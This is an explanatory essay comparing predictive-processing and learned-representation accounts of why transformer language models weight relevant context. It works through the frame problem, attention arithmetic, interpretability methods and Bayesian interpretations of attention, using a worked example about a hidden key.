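# Why language models focus on relevant context: predictive-processing and learned-representation accounts

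## What relevance means and how a language model reads its context

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and chatbots produce their answers by repeating this prediction. A prompt can run to many thousands of words, of which perhaps a few dozen bear on the answer. Models usually draw on those few dozen, although no programmer wrote a rule for identifying them. There are two main explanations. One comes from predictive processing, a theory that the mind works by reducing its prediction errors. The other appeals to the internal representations that a network learns from a large body of text. Comparing them requires distinguishing the meanings of "relevant" and understanding how a model uses earlier words, which both explanations depend on.

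A short passage shows what needs explaining:

> Maria keeps the spare key under the green pot. A green bus went by. To get in, she looked under the green ___

Any reader fills in "pot". Suppose a program takes the last word, "green", finds where it occurs earlier, and copies the word that came next. It finds two equally good matches, one followed by "pot" and the other by "bus". If it breaks the tie by taking the more recent one, it writes "bus". Matching the longer string "under the green" would produce "pot", but only because the passage happens to repeat that phrase. If the ending were "To get in, she tipped up that green ___", the longer string would no longer match, though the answer would still be "pot". That is the answer because keys open doors, Maria wants to get in, and people don't keep keys under passing buses.

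### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence met this difficulty long before language models existed. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out a way of describing actions in formal logic, which raised the problem of how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two formulas, one saying that painting an object changes its colour and the other that moving an object changes its position. If an object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, it follows that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving changes colour. A programmer can add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them, or nearly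 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians later found workable ways to state that, by default, things stay as they are unless something changes them, and this narrow version of the problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for a wider problem about relevance. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but did not connect it with its plan. The designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications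 to ignore, when the bomb goes off. Dennett thought the problem also arises for people, because we need to explain how they can make a midnight snack without reviewing irrelevant facts, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives.

Which facts are relevant depends on the situation. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now hold tea if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A rule for relevance must therefore depend on the situation, and the system must first recognize which situation it is in. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, called frames, such as one for a birthday party, each with a list of normally relevant facts. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that this leads to "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant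 frames for recognizing relevant facts".

Trying to write a rule for Maria's case leads to the regress. "Prefer the sentence about where things are kept" works here, but it would fail if she were chasing the bus, so it needs a second rule for when storage matters, and that rule has the same weakness. A programmer also cannot delimit the possibly relevant facts in advance. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) gives the example of someone choosing breakfast, where deforestation in Borneo turns out to be relevant because the margarine contains palm oil. The frame problem in this wider sense, also called the relevance problem, is how a system can act on what is relevant without first examining everything that is not.

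### Three senses of "relevant"

A piece of context has *predictive relevance* if knowing it improves the prediction of what follows. One can put a number on this by comparing the probability of the actual next word with and without that piece of context:

log₂ [ P(next word | context with the piece) / P(next word | context without it) ]

Suppose a model gives "pot" a probability of 0.8 after the full passage and 0.02 when the first sentence is missing. The first sentence makes "pot" 40 times more likely, so it is worth about 5.3 bits at this blank. The bus sentence may well have a slightly negative value, because it mentions a second green thing. Context like this, which resembles what is needed but does not help, is a *distractor*.

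A piece of context has *task relevance* if a person would judge it useful for the question or task at hand. Task relevance and predictive relevance often agree, but context can have either one without the other. If the story included the sentence "Her brother took the spare key to work this morning," anyone who needed to get into the house would find it useful. Yet it would do little to help predict the next word, because Maria doesn't know this and still looks under the green pot. If the story continued with "When she turned round, the green ___ had gone," the bus sentence would have high predictive relevance but would still be useless to a person looking for the key.

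Something has *agent relevance* if it matters to the system's own goals or needs. The pot matters in this way to Maria, who is standing outside a locked door, and the battery to R1. Philosophers who work on the frame problem often have this sense in mind. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, follows Dreyfus and Heidegger in tying context to an agent's concerns and projects. For example, a man mending a fence hears the washing machine finish and turns to the wet clothes because he needs them dry. A language model that completes Maria's story has no need of its own to get through the door. Some philosophers hold that relevance requires goals, and on their view a model could score perfectly on the first two senses without tracking relevance.

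### How a transformer computes the next word

Language models work on *tokens*, each of which is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training consists of next-token prediction, in which the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, if the next token is "pot", a model that gave it a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9 at that position, and one that gave it 0.8 has a loss of 0.2.

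Training of this kind, on text from the internet and elsewhere, produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* then adjusts the model using example conversations, human rankings of its answers and other rewards. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens. A network trained only on prediction may learn other abilities because they help it predict, and post-training optimizes for a different objective.

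Most current language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its *hidden state*. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. At the start, the three occurrences of "green" in Maria's story have the same vector apart from information about their positions. After some layers their vectors differ more, and the vector for the last "green" includes some information from "looked", "under" and "to get in". The model computes the probabilities for the blank from the final hidden state at the last token.

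Information moves between positions through *attention heads*, several of which work side by side in each layer. A head computes three vectors from each hidden state, using weights that it learned in training. The *query* represents what would be a good match for the current position, the *key* represents what a position offers for matching, and the *value* is the content that the head passes on. (This sort of key has nothing to do with Maria's.) For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, where both vectors have *d* numbers:

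score(*i*, *j*) = query(*i*) · key(*j*) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / sum of exp(score(*i*, *m*)) over all positions *m* up to *i*

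The head's output at position *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum excludes later positions because the model has to predict them.

An example with *d* = 4, so that √*d* = 2, and only three earlier positions is small enough to compute by hand. The first number in each vector stands for "comes right after the word green" and the second for "has to do with where the spare key is"; the other two are zero. In a real model, individual numbers seldom have such clear meanings. The query at the last "green" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

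| Earlier token | Its key vector | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 / 2 = 1 | 0.04 |
| "pot" | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 / 2 = 4 | 0.84 |
| "bus" | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 / 2 = 2 | 0.11 |

If the value at "pot" is (1, 0), the value at "bus" is (0, 1) and the value at "key" is (0, 0), the head's output is (0.84, 0.11), which is mostly the value from "pot" with a little from "bus". Later layers can turn that output into a high probability for "pot".

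With its second number set to zero, the query is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the head matches on "green" alone. "Pot" and "bus" then both score 2, and each gets a weight of 0.47, although the formula and the keys are the same as before. The head can give the relevant word more weight only if earlier layers have put the right information into the hidden states at "pot" and at the last "green", and if the head's weights use that information.

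### Looking inside the model

A correct prediction of "pot" does not show which earlier words produced it, so researchers intervene on the model's internal states or try to read them. They mostly use three techniques, each of which can give misleading results.

*Ablation* removes or blanks a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, to show what the model can no longer do without it. If the model stops answering "pot" when a head is ablated, that head contributed to the answer on that prompt. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that take over when the main one is removed, and cite a case in which they made up about 70% of the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups were opposing the removed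 component all along and that ablation only releases them. On both accounts, ablation understates what the component did.

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on a version of the story in which the spare key is under the green box, save the hidden state at "box", and paste it over the hidden state at "pot" in the original run. If the model now predicts "box", that state carried the difference between the two stories. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result applies only to that difference and the prompts tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of altered prompt could change the conclusion. Patching can also make a direction in the model's internal space seem important when the undisturbed model does not use it.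 *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points to earlier work in which a patch flipped a model's behaviour through such a direction.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states, such as whether a sentence bears on where the key is. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) counts this as a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. The obvious causal test is to delete the one direction that the probe relied on, but according to *Refit the Probe* (2026), this does not delete the information the probe was reading. More thorough erasure can show whether the model uses the information. Millière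 and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's states damaged its subject–verb agreement, so the model had been using that information.

### Two accounts

An attention head computes a score for every earlier position, including irrelevant ones such as the bus. Each score takes one short calculation and requires no list of things to ignore, so within a prompt of manageable length a transformer does not get stuck on the frame problem as Dennett's third robot did. The head's learned weights already determine what should match what, so it needs no further rule for this. This does not explain how training arrives at weights that match the right things.

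According to the *learned-representation account*, a model selects relevant context because training has given related items matching internal vectors. Keys, doors and hiding places appear together in many texts, and after training on those texts, a network's query at the last "green" fits the key vector at "pot" better than the one at "bus". Shea gives a similar account of deep networks in general. He writes that they build in assumptions of relevance, since each relevant past example has affected the whole pattern of weights, and a new input leads to an output without any search through stored memories. He thinks this mostly avoids the frame problem rather than solving it.

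The other account comes from predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain that Reynolds discusses in versions by Jakob Hohwy, Andy Clark and followers of Karl Friston. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and perception, learning and action all serve to reduce *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted input and the actual input. Such a system needs no separate rule of relevance, because a signal matters to the extent that it helps to reduce error. On one version, relevance is the weight the system gives to an error based on the signal's estimated reliability. Applied to language models, the idea is that a network trained to reduce its error on the next token will learn to give more weight to the earlier words that help it do so. "Pot" gets more weight than "bus" because, in passages like Maria's, using the hiding place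 leads to better predictions than using the most recent green object.

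## Relevance in the predictive-processing theory of mind

Predictive processing uses an idea from data compression to explain how relevance could result from reducing prediction error. In data compression, a sender sends fewer messages by transmitting only what the receiver could not have predicted. *Attention in the predictive mind* (Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, 2017) illustrates this with a network of informants. They could report everything they know about some business, or the person running the network could tell them what she already believes and ask only where she is wrong. The second method takes fewer messages if her beliefs are mostly right.

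On this theory, the brain works in the second way. It has a *generative model*, an internal model of the world that it uses to predict its sensory input at several levels. *The Many Faces of Attention* (Ransom and Fazelpour, 2020) gives an example from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in which the hypothesis at a high level is that there is a cat on a mat, and lower levels predict the texture of the fur and the colour of the mat. Predictions pass down the levels, and only the errors pass back up, where the brain uses them to revise the hypothesis that produced them until little error is left.

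Some errors are noise, though, and a brain that revised its beliefs after each of them would make those beliefs worse. So the theory weights each error by the signal's *precision*, the inverse of its variance. *Metacognitive Feelings* gives the example of driving on a foggy road at night, when a driver should rely less on what she sees and more on what she remembers of the road.

Suppose she expects a bend 10 metres ahead, with a variance of 4, and her eyes put it at 14 metres. The prediction error is 4. If both the expectation and the sighting follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the best estimate is:

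estimate = expected value + [precision of sighting / (precision of sighting + precision of expectation)] × prediction error

On a clear day the sighting might have a variance of 1. Its precision is then 1, the precision of the expectation is 1/4, and the fraction in brackets is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. She moves her estimate by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 metres.

| Situation | Variance of expectation | Variance of sighting | Share of the error used | Estimate |
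|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 13.2 |
| Fog | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| Clear day, road she knows well | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.8 |

The sighting is 14 metres in every row, but it gets less weight when there is fog or when the expectation is confident. *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (Granier, Petrovici and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of confidence with an example about bananas. Someone on a banana farm can be sure of seeing them, but someone in a tropical forest has to look.

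Granier and colleagues also show how a brain could learn its precisions. In their model, each signal contributes this much to the total that the brain tries to minimise:

½ × precision × error² − ½ × log(precision)

With the first term alone, the brain could set every precision to zero and ignore all errors. The second term prevents this by penalizing low precision. The two terms balance when the precision equals one divided by the average squared error, so if sightings in fog have a mean squared error of 16, their precision settles at 1/16. A precision is therefore a learned statistic about how large the errors in a kind of signal tend to be in a given context.

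The brain can also reduce error by acting. If a carpenter expects a nail to lie flush with the board and sees that it doesn't, he can hit it harder. In this theory, such action is called *active inference*, and a desire is a prediction that is false for now but that action can make true.

### Attention as expected precision

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2009 that "attention is simply the process of optimizing precision during hierarchical inference". Feldman and Friston developed the idea in 2010, and Hohwy defended it from 2012 on. Under this proposal, attending to something means giving more weight to prediction errors that one expects to be reliable. Because the weights sum to one, increasing one reduces others, which makes the system selective without a separate selection mechanism.

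Several familiar cases fit this theory. A sudden bang grabs attention because noise in our surroundings usually changes slowly, so an abrupt, strong signal is probably reliable. In a standard laboratory task, an arrow on a screen points to the place where a shape is about to appear. After some trials, people expect reliable signals from wherever the arrow points, give those signals more weight, and detect the shape faster.

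Ransom and colleagues object that people can also direct their attention at will. Their main example is a 1975 experiment in which Neisser and Becklen showed people two superimposed films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. People could easily follow either game and switch when they liked, but they were bad at following both. Predictive processing explains this difficulty well, since two games in one place at one time is a very improbable hypothesis. It explains less well how people choose which game to follow. The size of the prediction errors can't explain the choice, because someone following the hand game expects a hand game, so the ignored ball game produces the larger errors. Precision can't explain it either, because the viewer can switch on a whim even though both films are equally clear and nothing in her experience suggests that one will be more reliable.

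Hohwy answers that a decision to attend works like the arrow. When people choose to attend to a place, reliable signals from that place usually follow, and the brain learns this regularity. But Ransom and Fazelpour point out that the regularity holds for anything a person might choose, even lint on a sweater, so it cannot explain why the person chose one thing over another.

Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replies that the objection treats desire as an unanalysed extra. Predictive processing recasts desires as beliefs, so the circumstances that would have caused a desire to watch the ball game instead cause the corresponding belief, which changes the expected precisions. Ransom and Fazelpour respond that a person can keep her eyes on a page and shift only her attention to a lamp at the edge of her vision. Her body is already where it should be, so action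 has no false prediction about it to correct. They add that almost any explanation can be rewritten in the theory's terms afterwards, and that the real test is whether the theory predicts anything new.

Clark is right that rival theories don't explain where desires come from either, but his reply still leaves relevance unexplained. If someone attends to the ball game because of a belief about it, something must have brought up that belief and not another. Maria, standing at her door in good light, sees the green bus as clearly as the green pot, but the pot matters more because she wants to get in.

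In *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, Ransom and Fazelpour raise a related problem about how a person finds lost keys. If she tests the hypothesis "these are my keys" on everything in the room, the biggest errors come from the things that are not keys, and giving those errors more weight would draw her attention to the wrong objects. Hohwy replied that weight given to key-like features is automatically taken from the rest. Clark suggested that the brain first detects the feature provisionally and the person then looks at the right spot. That would work, but in the established models of visual search that Ransom and Fazelpour describe, the provisional signal indicates that a feature is present at some location, not that a prior prediction was wrong. The theory therefore still needs a way to explain this signal in its own terms.

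Some things are also relevant because a mistake about them would have bad consequences. Ransom and Fazelpour describe a walker who passes a yard where an unfriendly Doberman rushes the fence on about one day in twenty. She checks the yard every time, although she doesn't expect the dog to be there. Hohwy answered that if she knew exactly which days the dog was out, she would have no reason to look on the others. On his account, she looks because the dog's appearances are unpredictable and because she has learned that wrongly assuming it is absent can have bad consequences. This is a sensible account of the walker, but those consequences are bad because she prefers not to be startled, and that preference is a different quantity from the reliability of a signal. *Memory formation as selection* makes the same distinction between precision, which is estimated reliability, and salience, which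 is significance to the system.

In the discussion of the paper, Fazelpour asked whether task relevance reduces to expected precision at all, since relevant information may be noisy and irrelevant information clear. Hohwy accepted that the account needs "some more moves" to cover task relevance in the ordinary sense, and suggested that the tasks people take on tend to involve fairly precise signals. Many do, but someone straining to follow a friend's story at a loud party is attending to a very noisy signal.

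### From attention to the frame problem

Defenders of predictive processing have gone beyond explaining attention and offered a full solution to the frame problem. One such argument has three steps, and the first appeals to prior probabilities. A predictive agent enters any situation with some hypotheses far more probable than others, so it can ignore the improbable ones. Maria, for example, does not consider whether the key has dissolved. Priors are necessary for the solution but not sufficient, because she has them before the evidence comes in, and something improbable may turn out to matter, as deforestation in Borneo mattered to the choice of margarine.

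In the second step, errors and their precision let relevance change with events. If Maria hears a clear voice inside the house, which she believed was empty, the error raises the probability she gives to someone being able to open the door, and the pot matters less. She now understands the situation better, but she still has to decide what to do. Acting well depends on working out which consequences of an action matter, which Dennett's first robot failed to do.

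The third step therefore brings in active inference. An agent predicts the outcomes of each course of action and prefers actions that should either bring about the states it expects to be in or reduce its uncertainty. Lifting the pot does both, since Maria expects to end up indoors and will learn whether the key is there. Perception and action then follow the same principle, and something is relevant if it affects present or future prediction error.

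The argument is more complete than an appeal to precision alone because it includes preferences. But the agent must already have a set of possible actions and a prediction of each one's outcome. Linson, Clark, Ramamoorthy and Friston claimed in 2018 that active inference "dissolves" the frame problem because nested priors determine what is relevant. Reynolds objects that mapping all the priors of even one organism would be an enormous task, and suspects that the claim mostly redescribes the ability it is meant to explain.

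### Trade-offs in precision weighting

Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke (2022) combine predictive processing with a theory of what the cognitive scientist Vervaeke calls *relevance realization*, the continuing process by which an organism picks out what matters. They argue that an organism can't just maximise one quantity, because it faces trade-offs. The basic trade-off is between efficiency and resilience, and three others derive from it: exploiting a known source or exploring for a new one, specialising or generalising, and focusing or diversifying.

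Vervaeke, in *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, compares the second of these to drawing a line through scattered data points. A smooth line fits new cases better but misses the details of the current one, while a line through every point does the reverse. The driver faces the same trade-off when she sets her precisions. If she uses 0.8 of every error, she responds quickly to real changes but also to noise. If she uses 0.2, she is steadier but slower to notice that the road has moved. Because no single setting is best everywhere, Vervaeke proposes that the brain uses opposed processes that correct each other. Attention, for instance, moves between a network that keeps a person on task and one that lets her mind wander. Wandering turns up new things to attend to, and the task network discards most of them.

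Vervaeke does not think precision weighting can explain relevance by itself. He recalls being dismayed when Clark described it in terms of task relevance in 2017, because a system that weights signals by their relevance to a task must already be able to tell what is relevant. He now thinks predictive processing supplies the underlying mechanics of relevance realization, roughly as genetics does for evolution. On this view, the trade-offs emerge when an organism with those mechanics has to live in a complicated environment.

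Reynolds accepts that the trade-offs constrain what an organism can find relevant, but denies that they select anything in particular. A hungry animal may do well to explore, but the trade-off doesn't determine which of the many possible directions is promising or what should count as a sign that it is time to switch.

### Reynolds's objections

The first of Reynolds's own worries about the theory is how it explains switching between activities. An animal moves between feeding, fleeing, sleeping and play as its circumstances change, and many different choices at any given moment are compatible with minimising error in the long run. Defenders think precision controls the switching. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* describes a brain that continually estimates which strategy best reduces uncertainty, given the task and context, and can even turn off its higher-level predictions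 when raw sensory input is enough. Reynolds asks how such a system recognises that a new situation calls for a different strategy, and he fears a return of the regress that Dreyfus found in rules for choosing frames. He also notes that Clark claims only that choosing an action is no harder with predictive processing than with older approaches.

His second objection concerns where hypotheses come from. Bayes' rule, which the theory assumes the brain approximates, gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* as:

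P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / sum of P(*e* | *h′*) × P(*h′*) over all hypotheses *h′*

The sum covers only hypotheses the reasoner already has. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. If "snake" was never in the set, no evidence can raise its probability, however well a snake would explain the death. Philosophers call the step that adds it *abduction*, which is reasoning to a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Hohwy treats inference to the best explanation as essentially Bayesian, and Friston and others describe abduction as a Bayesian choice between models. Reynolds answers that many philosophers consider abduction and Bayesian inference different or even opposed, that abduction may be computationally intractable, and that nobody in the predictive-processing literature has shown the two to be equivalent. A defender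 could say that the brain's model generates new hypotheses by recombining parts it already has, such as shafts, snakes and narrow gaps. That is plausible, but there are a great many recombinations, and the brain would still have to solve the relevance problem to pick the few worth testing.

Reynolds's third objection is to the claim that relevance simply is precision weighting, which he finds in Andersen and colleagues and, by implication, in Hohwy. He thinks the claim begs the question. Precision weighting may well help a self-driving car in poor light, but on city streets the car must also respond to kangaroos, cyclists and people who step off the kerb. Calling the right response to each of them "high precision" doesn't show how a system arrives at it, so precision is in danger of becoming a "magic modulator".

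Reynolds also cites robots built on these principles, which had not matched the flexibility of animals. That evidence comes from surveys published in 2018 and 2021 and is the part of his argument most likely to become outdated, but his point about hypotheses does not depend on it. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) similarly argues that a newer account, which claims to solve the relevance problem with active inference, is inadequate as an explanation, as are its predecessors. It also argues that no other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem. Predictive processing is therefore no worse off than its rivals, except that its defenders have claimed to explain all of cognition with one principle.

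### What the model must already contain

The driver example can test whether precision weighting explains relevance or presupposes it. Her estimates were good because her model distinguished fog from clear weather. Suppose instead that her model treats them alike, and that half her journeys are in fog. The average squared error of her sightings is then (1 + 16) / 2 = 8.5, so she adjusts her estimate by 4 / (4 + 8.5) = 0.32 of every prediction error. She puts the bend at 11.3 metres in both conditions, relying too little on her eyes when it is clear and too much when it is foggy. She uses the same formula and has learned the correct average, but she doesn't know to keep track of fog rather than the day of the week or the number of parked cars.

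The simulations by Granier and colleagues have the same limit. In each trial, the researchers picked one of several contexts, each with its own mean and variance, and gave the network a pattern of activity unique to that context. The network learned how much to trust its predictions in each context, but it did not have to discover that the contexts existed or work out which one it was in.

Defenders of the theory can reply that learning supplies these distinctions too. A model that separates fog from clear weather makes smaller errors than one that doesn't, so a system that keeps reducing its errors should learn to separate them, and evolution may have built in other distinctions. Some theorists describe evolution as the reduction of surprise across generations, though Reynolds wonders in what sense a chance mutation is a prediction. This reply is convincing for fog, which drivers meet often,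 but weaker for Holmes's snake, because he had presumably never encountered the connection that mattered. In both cases the explanation of relevance depends on how the model acquired its structure, which precision weighting takes as given.

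## How far predictive processing describes a transformer

A language model gets its structure by reducing prediction error, so it looks like a promising case for predictive processing. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token training as a form of predictive coding, the neural-network version of the theory. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's predictive coding model of the visual cortex, each level of the network uses the errors passed up to it both to quickly correct its estimate of what is causing its input (perception) and to slowly adjust the strength of its connections (learning).

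A transformer uses prediction error only for learning. During training on Maria's story, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss at "pot". When the finished model processes the same story in a prompt, nothing computes that loss. "Pot" enters the bottom layer as an ordinary token vector, which is the same whether or not the model predicted the word. In a predictive coding network, by contrast, a well-predicted input would send almost no signal upward. When the transformer generates the next token itself, it has no received token to compare with its prediction.

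| | Predictive coding | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Small errors at every level | A high probability for the actual next token |
| When errors have an effect | During perception and learning | During training |
| What passes between levels | Predictions down, errors up | Hidden states up |
| What sets the weights | Inverse variance of each signal | Match between query and key |
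| Record of the past | A running estimate | All earlier tokens in the context |

Transformers and predictive coding are most alike in how they learn. Transformers learn by backpropagation, which uses the error at the output to calculate how to change each weight in the network. Predictive coding uses only local errors, but Rao and colleagues note that its weight changes converge to those of backpropagation under specific assumptions.

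The differences are larger when the model runs. Higher layers send nothing back to lower ones, except through the tokens the model writes, which become input to the first layer. A transformer could learn to compare its earlier predictions with the tokens that followed, because attention gives it access to hidden states used to make those predictions. But the design doesn't require this comparison, and what a layer adds to the residual stream is not in general a prediction error.

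The weights are also determined differently. The driver in fog gives her sighting less weight because sightings in fog have had large errors, whereas an attention head gives "pot" a weight of 0.84 because the key vector at "pot" matches the query. Training could produce keys that get low scores when a source is unreliable, and the score would then function partly as a precision. But the formula contains no estimate of variance, so the claim that a particular head weights by reliability needs evidence from that head.

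### Attention as inference over connections

There is a more abstract way to connect the two. Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, treat the tokens as nodes in a graph whose connections are unknown. Suppose that the last "green" in Maria's story should connect to exactly one earlier token. Every earlier token starts out equally likely, and a better match between query and key counts as stronger evidence for a connection. The attention weights are then the probabilities of the possible connections, and the head's output is an expected value:

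output = sum over *j* of P(connection to *j* | query and keys) × value(*j*)

On this reading, the head has not retrieved "pot" so much as put a probability of 0.84 on "pot" being the right source.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out what must hold for these weights to be posterior probabilities, meaning probabilities updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. One sufficient model assumes that the true source produces the query by adding Gaussian noise to its own key. The noise has variance √*d*, and each source needs a prior probability proportional to exp(squared length of its key / 2√*d*). The example from the first section, with *d* = 4, then works out as follows:

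| Earlier token | Prior from key length | Relative likelihood of the query | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| "pot" | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| "bus" | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The posteriors exactly equal the attention weights. With equal priors, the posteriors would be 0.17, 0.60 and 0.22, so the match depends on giving "pot" the highest prior only because its key vector is long. Priors that produce this match exist for any set of keys, including the random keys in an untrained network. The model also gives every source the same variance, and therefore the same precision, so at least in this model, attention weights are Bayesian posteriors but not precision weights.

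Singh and Buckley do offer a link to precision. They modify a predictive coding network so that each unit is uncertain which of its inputs to connect to. An input's contribution then becomes

softmax(−error²) × precision × error

They argue that the softmax term is functionally equivalent to precision, since both scale the effect of an error. But the formula also contains a separate precision term, which depends on how reliable a signal usually is, whereas the softmax term favours whichever input best fits the current estimate. For example, if two inputs have equal precision and errors of 1 and 2, the softmax term gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The comparison also covers only a single attention head, and they leave multiple heads and layers to future work.

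Even a correct posterior over sources would not guarantee a good prediction, because a head averages its values into one vector, and averaging can lose distinctions. Chedid gives the example of two equally likely contexts, where a certain token should have a 90% chance of coming next in one and a 10% chance in the other. If both contexts produce the same vector, later layers can do no better than predict 50% for each. Whether the head has kept the information needed for prediction depends on what the values contain and how later layers use them.

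### Why every softmax minimises free energy

Karl Friston's version of predictive processing says that the brain minimises *free energy*, a quantity that combines prediction error with departure from prior beliefs. Attention weights also minimise something called free energy, which can make a transformer look like an instance of Friston's theory. For weights *w* that sum to one, the quantity is, up to a constant factor,

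*F*(*w*) = sum of *w*(*j*) ln *w*(*j*) − sum of *w*(*j*) × score(*j*)

The second sum rewards putting weight on good matches, and the first rewards spreading it out. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, give a short proof that softmax strikes the best balance. Write *s*(*j*) for the softmax weights and *Z* for the sum of exp(score(*j*)). By the definition of softmax, score(*j*) = ln *s*(*j*) + ln *Z*. Substituting this gives

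*F*(*w*) = sum of *w*(*j*) ln [*w*(*j*) / *s*(*j*)] − ln *Z*

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when *w* equals *s* and positive otherwise, and ln *Z* doesn't depend on *w*, so only the softmax weights give the minimum.

In Maria's case the scores are 1, 4 and 2. Free energy is −3.43 with equal weights, −4.00 with all the weight on "pot", and −4.17 with the softmax weights. When the query matches only on "green", the scores are 0, 2 and 2, and the head splits most of its weight equally between "pot" and "bus". Those weights also minimise free energy, at −2.76. Every softmax in a network with random parameters minimises it too. The proof doesn't depend on training, the next token or whether a match is useful, so it can't explain why a model gives more weight to relevant words.

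The "energy" in the softmax expression is also just a negative match score. Friston's free energy concerns how well a model accounts for sensory input, which nothing in the expression measures.

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, prove the stronger result that a whole attention layer can be one step of gradient descent on a free energy. The step pulls a token's vector towards transformed versions of the other tokens' vectors. For this to hold exactly, all these vectors must have the same length, and the weights that produce the values must be a multiple of those that match queries to keys. Ren and colleagues note that practical attention layers do not usually tie the value weights in this way. Even when the result holds exactly, moving closer to the surrounding tokens is a different goal from predicting the next token.

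### Does predictive training produce Bayesian updating?

A better argument for the predictive-processing account starts from the training objective. Average next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities given the context. If hidden facts about the text affect what comes next, the true probabilities are an average of those implied by each possible set of facts, weighted by its posterior probability. A perfect predictor would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner. This theorem describes the ideal for any kind of network, but doesn't show that a particular network comes close to it.

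Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested how closely real transformers match Bayesian inference. They used small tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior, with far too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, each sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs and reveals the pairs one at a time. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, and a Bayesian reasoner would give each a probability of one third. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

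Another task used a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on the current state. Each sequence began with the rules of a new process with five hidden states. After each symbol, an ideal observer would update the probability of each state, allow for a possible move, and predict the next symbol. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length it had trained on. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50, which is nearly 400 times the error at 20 but still small. Because the error grew smoothly, with no jump at step 20, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a general updating procedure. A version trained without attention in its top two layers did reasonably well at 20 steps but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50.

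Ablating any layer of the network increased its error on the pairing task more than tenfold, and ablating one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than ablating any other. That head's keys for different inputs were nearly orthogonal, which kept the candidates separate. In later layers, the queries aligned more and more closely with the candidates that the evidence had not ruled out. Linear probes suggested that attention mostly moved information to where it was needed, and that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did most of the numerical updating.

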